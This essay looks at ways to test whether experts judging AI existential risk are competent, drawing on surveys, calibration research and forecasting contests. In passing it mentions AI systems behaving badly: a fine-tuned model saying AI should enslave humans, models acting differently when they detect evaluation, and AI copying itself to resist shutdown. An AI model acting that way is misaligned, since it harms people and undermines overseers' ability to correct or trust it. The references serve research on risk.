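Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* The experts rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. All of them said they knew something about "machine learning algorithms", but many said they knew little or nothing about some of the other ideas.

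| Idea | What it means | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI systems with very different goals tending to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
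| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which variables depend directly on each other | 41% |

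In Field's survey, 21% of the AI experts said they knew a fair amount about instrumental convergence or knew it well. About 16% more knew a little, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term without knowing much about it. The abstract is therefore wrong to say that only 21% had heard of it, and quoting that claim understates how familiar the experts said they were with the idea.

People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.40 and −0.05. Familiarity with scalable oversight was associated with a larger difference on another question. Only 15% of those who knew the idea agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if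 they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But the survey doesn't support using a short vocabulary quiz to find skeptics whose opinions deserve less weight.

### From unfamiliarity to error

One problem is that people can know an idea without knowing its name. Nearly everyone who trains a model tries to reduce its average error on the training data, yet 43% of these experts had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", the term for doing this. The same may be true of instrumental convergence, since most of the experts didn't know the term, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means.

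The sample was also small and unusual. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample. Most of these researchers came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Their average ratings of the nine statements about AI are all consistent with only seven of them having answered. If so, none of the seven agreed that we can always turn AI off.

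Even a group of seven safety researchers can affect the comparison between 15% and 41%. If 23% of the sample knew about scalable oversight, that is about 26 people, and about four of them thought we could always turn AI off. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26, leaving them out would raise the share from 15% to about 21%. A gap at least as large as the one between 21% and 41% would occur by chance about one time in ten.

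Even a solid correlation between knowing the arguments and worrying about AI risk wouldn't show which came first. People who find the risk plausible are more likely to keep reading about it, and so to learn what instrumental convergence is, than people who find it silly. Only one part of the survey, a small experiment, could have shown that learning the arguments changes people's minds. Each person read one of four short passages, chosen at random. One was an ordinary news story about AI misuse, and the others included a warning about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but too little to rule out chance. However, only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and people learn little from a few minutes of reading.

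ESPAI, the much larger survey of AI researchers, gives another reason for doubt. In 2023, it asked people how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports separately on those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%, the same as for everyone else. AI Impacts uses this to argue that the 5% figure didn't come from worried people being keener to take the survey. The result also suggests that researchers who have thought little about the subject are not especially dismissive of it.

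The two surveys may not conflict. A researcher who thinks the risk is 5% could also think that people generally overstate it, having seen estimates of 50% in the news. People also like round numbers, so groups with somewhat different opinions can share a median of 5%. And someone can think about a subject without knowing the arguments. A 5% estimate from someone who can't remember considering the question deserves very little weight, but a person who admits this is at least not overrating themselves.

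A more basic problem with testing people on a field's vocabulary is that the field might be wrong. Most astronomers would fail a test on astrologers' terms, but that is no reason to trust astrologers about the future. A skeptic could make the same objection to questions about coherent extrapolated volition. A fairer test would ask about facts that both sides accept once they have seen the evidence, such as whether researchers have observed models behaving differently when they detect that they are being evaluated. A reviewer who doesn't know the answer has missed something relevant, whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

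### Epistemic trespassing

Field also found that safety researchers were slightly less familiar than other experts with some machine learning ideas, especially harder ones such as Markov random fields. This could be chance, since the sample included so few safety researchers. Markov random fields also matter little for understanding today's language models, so worried researchers can be excused for not knowing about them, as skeptics can for not knowing about coherent extrapolated volition. But someone who expects a particular training method to produce a deceptive model does need to know what that method does to the model.

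The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), describes people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they are not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later made unsupported medical claims for vitamin C. Epistemic trespassing is especially tempting when a question needs evidence from several fields, because people in each field can reasonably feel that the question belongs to them. Trespassers also have trouble noticing that they are trespassing, for the reason Kruger and Dunning gave.

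The chance of an AI catastrophe is a question of this kind. It depends on machine learning, computer security, economics, biology and politics, and nobody is an expert in all of them. An engineer who builds language models may be trespassing when they say that governments would step in before anything terrible happened, and so may a philosopher who has studied power-seeking for ten years when they predict what the next round of training will do to a model. A tester should have the same doubts about both, even though their conclusions point in opposite directions.

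Experts who make judgments outside their field often reply that their skills carry over, and sometimes they do. A statistician can find a mistake in a biologist's analysis without knowing much biology. And if officials ignored everyone who spoke outside their own field, nobody would be left to estimate the overall risk. It is more useful to ask experts which parts of an estimate come from their own knowledge, which they took from someone else, and which they guessed. If an engineer says "I know how fast these systems are improving, but I'm guessing about the politics", an official knows which part to check with someone else. It is more worrying when the engineer can't tell what they know from what they are guessing.

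### Invented terms

People can easily claim to know terms they don't. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus and colleagues developed a way to detect this in *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003). They asked people to rate their familiarity with a long list of names and terms, a fifth of which were invented. People who recognize the real items but not the invented ones probably know something. If they claim to know both kinds equally often, their claims aren't evidence of knowledge.

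Feeling like an expert seems to make people more likely to claim knowledge they don't have. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people about 15 financial terms, including three invented ones such as "pre-rated stocks". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. In another experiment, warning people that some terms were invented did not weaken this link. An easy geography quiz made people feel knowledgeable and led them to claim more familiarity with places that don't exist.

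An item for AI safety could ask experts whether they have never heard of, have heard of, or could explain each of these terms: reward hacking, scalable oversight, bounded goal annealing, empirical risk minimization, sparse autoencoder and Kessler regularization. A safety researcher might claim to know "bounded goal annealing", which is invented, and a machine learning engineer might do the same with "Kessler regularization", the other invented term.

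Suppose a full list has 20 real terms and five invented ones.

| Expert | Real terms they say they could explain | Invented terms they say they could explain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 points |
| Karl | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 50 points |

A survey that used only self-ratings on the real terms would rank Ines above Karl. When the invented terms are included, the tester can learn nothing from her claims, while Karl's look honest. She may still know a great deal, but the tester will have to assess her knowledge another way.

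AI researchers often coin new terms, so the tester should search for each invented term shortly before the test and ask specialists whether it is too close to a real one. An expert may also work out a plausible meaning from the words and sincerely think they have seen the term before. Asking for a one-sentence definition of any term they claim they can explain would help separate these cases. An expert with a perfect score may know what every term means but still be unable to say whether any of the arguments work.

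### Explaining how something works

People often discover how little they understand something when they have to explain it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then to explain step by step and in detail how some of them worked. When people rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The same exercise had little or no effect on how well people thought they knew a procedure or the plot of a film. One likely reason for the illusion is that people can see a device working and mistake this for knowing how it works.

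Someone who uses language models every day could easily make the same mistake. A tester might ask them to rate their understanding of how developers train these models, and then to answer this question:

"Explain step by step how training a language model on people's ratings of its answers could make it more convincing without making it more accurate. How would you check whether this had happened?"

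A good explanation would cover roughly the following steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the ones they prefer.
2. A second model learns to predict their choices.
3. Training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly.
4. If people regularly miss a certain kind of mistake, confident answers containing it can score as well as correct ones, or better.
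5. The language model then gives more of those answers, although nobody wanted it to.

A worried expert who goes straight from "people rate the model's answers" to "so it learns to deceive us" has skipped the steps that would lead to that result, and so has a skeptic who concludes "so it learns the truth." To check what the model learns, someone could choose questions with known answers that the raters find hard to judge, and compare the model's answers before and after training.

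The tester needs a specialist to mark the explanations, but not to notice a change in someone's self-rating. An expert who rates their understanding at six out of seven before explaining and three afterward has found a gap without help and admitted it. An expert who explains poorly and still says six is more likely to have unrecognized incompetence, and the specialist is essential for detecting it. The test should take place in person, because current language models could write a good answer.

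### Stating the other side's case

In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an *ideological Turing test*, in which people argue for a view they reject and pass if its supporters can't tell they are pretending. The name comes from Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could be mistaken for a person in conversation.

For AI risk, a tester could ask a worried expert to write 200 words explaining why the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is below 1%, as someone who believed it would. A skeptic would write 200 words on why it is above 10%. Supporters of each view then read the imitation alongside a text by a real supporter and try to pick the real one. If ten judges each see one pair and five pick correctly, the imitation was as good as the original. If nine or more pick correctly, the imitator probably missed something, since guessing would produce that result only about 1% of the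 time. The tester should ask the judges what gave the imitation away, because an odd turn of phrase matters less than a missing argument.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a looser version of this in the project with 11 worried and 11 skeptical forecasters, an *adversarial collaboration* in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In 2023, the participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they were supposed to summarize each other's views. At the end, everyone listed what they thought were the three best arguments on each side.

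Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues conclude in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the worried and skeptical groups could each summarize the other's arguments well. The worried participants knew that skeptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human would be very hard, and that the case for AI risk relies more on theory than on evidence. The skeptics knew that worried people expect rapid progress, think alignment is a hard technical problem, and fear that competition will make companies careless. One skeptic, speaking in the worried group's voice, complained about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

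However, the skeptics' list lacked the argument that came first on the worried group's own list, which was that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed this. It may be an important omission, because it is the mirror image of the skeptics' own leading argument. Suppose an outcome requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance of all five is

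0.8⁵ = 0.33.

The chance of catastrophe is 33% if catastrophe requires all five steps, and 67% if safety does. People who can recite every other argument may still disagree about which outcome is the default, and a skeptic who hasn't noticed this dispute has missed a large part of the case for worry.

The omission doesn't prove that the skeptics had missed the argument, since the survey asked for only three. The worried group's summary also left things out, such as the skeptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. The organizers judged whether the summaries matched. They asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group (seven of the skeptics and six of the worried participants were satisfied or very satisfied), but never directly asked whether the other group understood their arguments. Some participants said in their comments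 that it didn't.

### How little they moved

The skeptics began with a median forecast of 0.10% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended at 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its 11 members lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Only one of the six mentioned a point a skeptic might have made, about how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

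This is some evidence against the idea that skeptics would worry more if they knew the arguments. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. The organizers had the skeptics read a long series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists. But there were only 11 skeptics, and the organizers had chosen them partly because they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and given good reasons. They were therefore probably harder to persuade than a typical engineer who has never read about the subject.

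The groups did learn where they disagreed. Both expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with the skeptics putting the probability at 90% and the worried group at 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, not far from the worried group's 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues also found deeper differences. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out.

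An official might see the small changes as evidence that both sides were stubborn, but someone with a very low forecast should not expect to raise it much. A coherent person's current forecast equals the average of the forecasts they expect to have later. If a skeptic at 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance of being at 1% after reading more, then their expected future forecast would be at least

0.20 × 1% = 0.2%,

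which is twice what they say now. They can't expect more than a 10% chance of reaching 1%. This doesn't make 0.1% the right answer, but it does mean that a tester can't identify closed minds just by looking for small updates.

Participants chose questions whose answers might change their minds by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one skeptic and one worried participant, learning the answer should narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The skeptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the worried group would become less worried if it was no. If an expert names such an event in advance and says how far it would move their view, a tester can check that prediction later.

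Experts in other subjects don't often switch sides either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports on interviews and surveys with 29 scholars who had completed 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. The study did not include scholars who abandoned a collaboration partway through, and they might have changed their views even less.

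### Predicting experiments before seeing the results

Being able to explain an argument is different from knowing what an AI system will do. Researchers can test their knowledge of AI systems by writing down their predictions for an experiment before they see the results.

In 2023, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, asked readers to predict his team's findings about a small AI system that found cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese had always been in the top-right part of the maze. The team then moved it elsewhere and studied what the system did and how it worked. Before publishing the results, they asked readers for probabilities on more than a dozen questions.

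In the invitation, TurnTrout promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive. Without that promise, people who knew a result was about to be published could guess that the method had worked, because researchers often leave failures unpublished. TurnTrout also gave credit for making any prediction at all, since experts who fear looking foolish have a reason not to answer.

One question was whether some of the system's choices depended on internal signals that people could easily interpret, such as one that represented its destination. Four readers put the probability at 50%, 65%, 70% and 90%. The team later found that changing a single number inside the system often sent it to a place in the maze that they had chosen, so the answer seems to be yes. The readers' average Brier score was 0.12, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but four answers to one question are very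 weak evidence of anyone's skill.

On another question, the readers' scores depend heavily on how the outcome is judged. Readers estimated the probability that the team could easily edit the system to make it go to a range of places in at least three-quarters of mazes. One reader said 25%, and another said 93% for a slightly looser version of the question. The team's method worked reliably for places in the upper right of the maze but less reliably elsewhere. If that counts as a success, the readers' Brier scores are 0.56 and 0.005. If it doesn't, they are 0.06 and 0.86. A tester who judged the outcome carelessly could therefore have declared either reader incompetent.

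The team also recorded its own predictions. It correctly predicted that the system would be less likely to go for cheese that was farther away in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the path. It was wrong about how the system's distance from the top-right corner would affect its choice, and said the result was confusing. The team had worked on the system for weeks, so someone new to it would have no reason to be embarrassed about getting the same question wrong.

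Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. For example, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Because the list included results that never happened, this is better evidence than asking people afterward, when many would say they had expected the real ones. But surprise ratings are not probabilities, so they can't show whether anyone was well calibrated. If nearly everyone was surprised, the ratings also can't show much about individual incompetence.

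Wen and colleagues' panels predicted poorly when they chose between research ideas, and researchers in other exercises have too. For six experiments in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers, including the one running the experiment, predicted the main results and were often wrong.

A low score on this kind of test therefore doesn't make someone worse than other researchers. A low score is more worrying if the person was also very sure of their answers, because their estimates of AI risk may be overconfident too.

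Some evidence from AI models suggests that explaining and predicting are separate skills. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on thousands of questions about recent scientific advances. When asked which of four possible approaches to a problem had worked, GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, it was right only 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no".

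People may not have the same weakness, and newer models may have less of it. But Tetlock's political experts also knew their subjects well and forecast them badly. If an AI expert clearly explains how a model could come to resist shutdown, a tester has reason to think the expert understands the argument. To learn whether the expert can also judge how likely that outcome is, the tester would still have to score the expert's probabilities on questions whose answers can be checked.

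## Deciding what a poor score means

Even a fairly good test will wrongly flag many competent experts if most test-takers are competent. Suppose that 20 of 100 experts have unrecognized incompetence. A test that detects 70% of them but also flags 10% of the other 80 would flag 14 incompetent experts and 8 competent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with the fault | 14 | 6 | 20 |
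| Experts without it | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Of the 22 people the test flags, 14 (64%) have the fault. That share depends heavily on how common the fault is. If only five of the 100 experts had it, about 27% of those flagged would have it, and if 50 did, about 88% would. Nobody knows how common the fault is among people who judge AI risk. About three-quarters of the experts on Cooke's panels had poor calibration scores, but those panels didn't check whether the experts could recognize the problem.

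Testing the 22 people again helps a great deal if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 9.8 of the 14 people who have the fault and 0.8 of the eight who don't, so about 92% of the 10.6 people flagged twice would have the fault. But just over half of the 20 people with the fault would be missed, because they passed one of the tests.

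The gain shrinks if both tests share a flaw. Suppose both consist mainly of questions about AI benchmarks, and four of the eight competent people failed the first test only because they expected slower progress, as most forecasters did. They will fail the second test for the same reason.

| Competent people who failed because of a shared flaw | Flagged twice, with the fault | Flagged twice, without it | Share correctly flagged |
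|---|---|---|---|
| None of the eight | 9.8 | 0.8 | 92% |
| Four of the eight | 9.8 | 4.4 | 69% |
| All eight | 9.8 | 8 | 55% |

In the last row, two tests are worse than one because the second clears some people who have the fault but nobody without it. The second test should therefore be a different kind of test from the first. For example, someone who did badly at forecasting benchmark results could next explain how a training method works.

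### Five questions about a poor score

A tester can avoid many wrong verdicts by asking five questions in order. An early answer can make the later questions pointless. For example, if nobody understood a test question, there is no reason to check whether bad luck affected the answers.

| Question | Points toward unrecognized incompetence | Points to something else |
|---|---|---|
| Was the question clear? | The expert understood it as the tester did | The expert's answer makes sense on another reading |
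| Was the sample large enough? | Luck is a poor explanation, even allowing for linked questions | There were few questions, or one event decided many of them |
| Did everyone miss in the same direction? | Others with the same information did much better | Most of the panel made the same mistake |
| Did the expert revise when shown the error? | They deny a clear error, or admit it and then repeat it | They can say what went wrong, and they do better next time |
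| Does the tested skill bear on the target question? | The target judgment relies on the same skill | The target judgment relies mostly on other knowledge |

The expert who was 90% sure of each of 20 answers about AI got only 13 right. Suppose four of the questions were ambiguous because they asked about the "release" of a model without saying whether a limited preview counted, and the expert got two of them right and two wrong. The tester should drop all four, because dropping only the wrong answers would let any expert reach a good score by disputing the questions they missed. That leaves 11 right out of 16, and a score that low would still happen only about 2% of the time if the expert's 90% were accurate.

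Suppose that three of the five remaining mistakes came from one event, the delay of a single model. Counting those three questions as one leaves 11 right out of 14, and bad luck would produce a result at least that poor about 16% of the time. The tester should ask more questions before going further.

Suppose the expert then answers 40 new questions on unrelated subjects, is again 90% sure each time, and gets 26 right. If that confidence were justified, a score this low would happen by chance only about once in 50,000 tries. Other panelists with the same information got 34 right, so the whole panel didn't make the same error. When shown the results, the expert says the questions were trivial, and is still 90% sure of each of the next 20 answers.

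This last response is the best evidence that the expert can't see the problem, but a tester can misread it. Some people agree with any criticism out of politeness, and some defend their answer because the tester's is wrong. The tester should ask for the expert's reasons, have a specialist check them, and see whether the expert's confidence changes on new questions.

The fifth question determines which tasks the verdict applies to. The record is directly relevant if a funder wants this expert to estimate the chance that a safety method will fail within a year, but it is very little evidence of how well they would find a gap in a mathematical proof.

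### What to do about the expert

A survey organizer, a funder and an AI laboratory could reasonably respond to the same poor score in different ways.

| Response | When it fits | Cost if the expert was competent |
|---|---|---|
| Lower weight | Many other people answered the same question | A little lost information |
| Exclusion | The answers are impossible, or the expert failed several different kinds of test | A lost opinion, and perhaps a result tilted toward one side |
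| Feedback and a retest | The organization will rely on this person for years | A few hours of their time |
| Pairing a domain expert with a forecaster | The question needs both subject knowledge and good probabilities | A second fee, and the risk that the forecaster talks the expert out of a correct view |
| Limiting what the expert is asked | They are sound on one part of the question | A lost opinion on the other parts |

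Whether a survey organizer gives a poor scorer less weight or excludes them can change the survey's main result. Suppose nine panelists put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, and a tenth, who did badly on the seed questions, says 50%. The average is 9.5% with equal weights, 7.4% if the tenth panelist gets half the weight of the others, and 5% if the tenth is excluded. An organizer who relied on a single test could easily be wrong about the tenth panelist, and so should publish the average both with and without that person's answer. Cooke's classical model sets the weights by formula, which at least stops an organizer from choosing them after seeing the panelists' answers.

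A funder usually has fewer experts and can ask each one different questions. An engineer who forecasts badly may still be the best person to say whether a proposed experiment would work. The funder can rely on the engineer for that and ask someone with a good forecasting record how likely the project is to succeed.

For a laboratory choosing people to approve the release of new models, missing an incompetent reviewer is worse than wrongly flagging a competent one. The laboratory could therefore flag anyone who fails *either* of two independent tests. In the invented example, this would catch 18.2 of the 20 people with the fault but also flag 15.2 competent people, so only 54% of the flags would be right. That is acceptable if a second reviewer simply checks the flagged person's work, but far too low if the flagged person loses their job.

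### How well calibration training works

Feedback is worth trying because a short course can reduce overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, the organizers randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of online training. The training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, and to watch for overconfidence. They also took a quiz that showed how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

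Among people working alone, confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.3 percentage points without the training and 2.0 points with it. In online teams of about 15, the gap was 2.8 points without the training and 0.7 with it. The benefit lasted through each forecasting season of about nine months. Practice alone did much less, as people in their third year were about as well calibrated as people in their first.

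Training improved accuracy only slightly. The outcome that solo forecasters thought most likely came true 60.7% of the time without training and 61.5% with it. Forecasters could also choose when to answer, and questions usually get easier as the deadline approaches. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a four-year geopolitical tournament using scores that account for timing, and concluded that training and teamwork may not improve foresight measured this way.

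Overconfidence and poor discrimination also need different remedies. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, asked 84 students which of two periods a work of art came from. Some students then spent a few minutes going over a graph comparing their confidence with their accuracy. Others had a half-hour lecture on art history, and the rest had no training. All of them then judged new works. The two kinds of training had different effects on how students judged the harder ones.

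| Training | Overconfidence before and after (points) | Discrimination before and after | Correct answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on confidence | 18.8, 10.6 | 0.048, 0.039 | 56%, 58% |
| Art history lecture | 17.6, 18.4 | 0.054, 0.092 | 57%, 71% |

The lecture taught the students a lot about art but didn't teach them how much they still didn't know. On the easier works, their overconfidence rose from 4 points to 11. If a laboratory sends an overconfident engineer to a seminar on AI risk, or an overconfident philosopher to a machine learning course, that person might likewise learn more and become even more overconfident.

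The evidence on whether better calibration carries over to an expert's own field is mixed. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (2019), Babadimas, Boras and colleagues asked 54 petroleum engineering students and recent graduates for ranges they were 80% sure contained the true answer. On general knowledge questions, the trained group's ranges contained the answer 42% of the time before training and 59% afterward. On petroleum engineering questions, their ranges contained it about 50% of the time, almost the same as for people who received no training in the study.

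About half of the improvement carried over if we compare the trained group with its own starting point, but none did if we compare it with the untrained group. Neither comparison is very good. The study was small, and 72% of the untrained group had already learned about calibration elsewhere, compared with 40% of the trained group, which could have hidden a real benefit. Babadimas and colleagues review earlier work in which training helped with similar tasks but helped less, or not at all, with different ones.

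A tester should therefore give AI experts feedback on questions about AI. Experts could predict the results of 20 forthcoming experiments, see their scores, and then predict 20 more. The training can be short. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* found that less than 30 minutes of the harder version of its training modestly reduced overconfidence among business students forecasting college football games. To check general forecasting ability before and after the training, a tester could use *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which takes an hour and, according to its developers, explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy.

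Extending any of this to estimates of catastrophe is a much bigger step. The government agency that wrote the questions for the geopolitical tournament deliberately avoided events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Most skeptics and some worried experts put the probability of AI catastrophe below 10%. Learning to say 80% instead of 90% about an election doesn't give someone practice at choosing between 1% and 0.01%.

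### How people can misuse the tests

A tester can make opponents look incompetent by choosing the subject, even if every question is fair. Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have mostly been too low, while several company leaders' predictions of when AI would replace human work have been too early. A tester worried about AI could ask 20 questions about benchmarks and a skeptical one could ask 20 about jobs, and each might sincerely think theirs was the important subject.

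The best safeguard is for opponents to write the questions together. Each side could propose 30 and remove any of the other side's that seem loaded. They could then draw ten at random from each list. Questions from a third party also help. In the geopolitical tournament, the agency that funded the competing research teams wrote the questions, so none of the teams could choose subjects that suited its own forecasters. Writing the questions together won't reveal a mistake that both sides share, so someone outside the debate should also review the list.

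Experts can also train to get better scores. Calibration training is a legitimate way to do this because it teaches them to give honest probabilities, but some tricks raise a score without improving anyone's judgment. The simplest is to wait. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. Ruth says 60% for the first 50 days and 95% for the rest, so her average Brier score is 0.081. Jonas says nothing until day 51, then says 95%, and scores 0.0025. His lower score makes him look far better, although he was no more accurate than Ruth on any day when both had a forecast. Schuler and colleagues note that filling in the group's average for the missing days still rewards delay, because that average usually improves as well.

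Giving everyone the same deadline prevents this. New questions in an unfamiliar format make memorized answers useless, and scoring discrimination as well as calibration identifies people who have only learned to hedge. The tester also has to decide whether experts may use AI. Top human forecasters already do, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Experts who will have AI tools on the job could reasonably use them in the test, but a tester who wants to know what experts can notice alone will have to supervise them.

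A more serious danger is that somebody will use the tests to suppress dissent. A company could test only the employee who objects to a release, and a campaign group could test only the scientist who calls its warnings exaggerated. If either keeps testing the same person, it will probably get the result it wants. A test that wrongly flags 10% of competent people has a 41% chance of flagging a given competent person at least once in five independent attempts.

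To guard against this, an organization should give everyone in the same role the same tests and decide in advance what counts as failing and what the consequences will be. The people marking the answers shouldn't know the experts' names or their views on AI risk. The organization should also publish how many people on each side failed, since a large difference may mean that the questions favored one side. Even if a dissenter fails, the organization still has to answer what they said. If an employee with a poor forecasting record says that the safety team tested the wrong version of a model, anyone can check which version the team tested.

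### AI forecasters as an outside comparison

If the experts on a panel share an error, their answers need to be compared with answers from outside the panel. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring superforecasters for this costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI forecasting system can now answer the same questions on the same day as the experts.

Suppose a researcher forecasts 40 unrelated questions about AI and gets a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than always saying 50%. If an AI system with access to the same published information scored 0.15, the researcher missed something that could have improved the forecasts. If the system scored 0.23, the questions may simply have been hard, or the system may have made the same mistakes. The tester needs to record the system's forecasts at the same time as the researcher's, because a system that answers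 later may have read about the outcomes.

The comparison is useful only if the system forecasts well, and the best systems now do on short-range questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, the first named system to do so. The overall difference between Cassi and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance (a one-sided *p*-value of 0.41). This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, but it fits equal accuracy better than a clear lead for either side.

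Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last answered in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and keep revising. It also complains that some of the supposedly harder questions, such as "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?", can largely be answered from a database. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but these are fair points.

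A Metaculus competition avoids the problem with the dates because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The best people still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals each beat every AI system.

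But a tester can't use just any system. A team of all 274 systems in the summer competition finished 12 points behind the professionals. Some systems may also rely on other people's forecasts. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. If such a system beats an expert, that still shows that the expert did worse than the market, but the system and the market should then be counted as a single comparison.

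### Why short-run parity doesn't settle questions about risk

The questions in these contests settle quickly. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus scored 297 questions, all due to be settled between January and May. AI policymakers more often need to know what would happen if a government passed a law or a company released a model.

Questions like these are *conditional*. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around November 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer systems have probably improved, but the experts Alexander spoke to thought they were still behind top superforecasters. Nobody can say by how much until the institute finishes a new experiment.

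Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show whether a policy works. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will be in a dangerous phase next year. A safety law has an 80% chance of passing if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't, and the law reduces the chance of a serious accident either way.

| | Chance of an accident with the law | Chance of an accident without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous phase | 30% | 40% |
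| Safe phase | 5% | 10% |
| Correct conditional forecast | 25% | 16% |

The correct forecast is that an accident is more likely if the law passes, because governments tend to pass such laws when AI is dangerous. Someone who took this to mean that the law causes accidents would repeal something that was saving lives. Testers also can't directly check how the law affects the risk of an accident, because they see what happens either with the law or without it, but not both. The institute's researchers hope to get around this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. But skill at predicting a game may not carry over to AI policy.

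Long-run risk is harder still to forecast. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI systems' great advantage is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on detailed research and the past rates of similar events. For example, they can read Ethiopian election results in Amharic or monitor the Vatican's newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. But there is no past rate of AI-caused extinction, and no record of settled forecasts to show whether a system can estimate that risk well. People's short-run accuracy has had no clear link with their views on long-run risk, and nobody has shown that AI systems are different.

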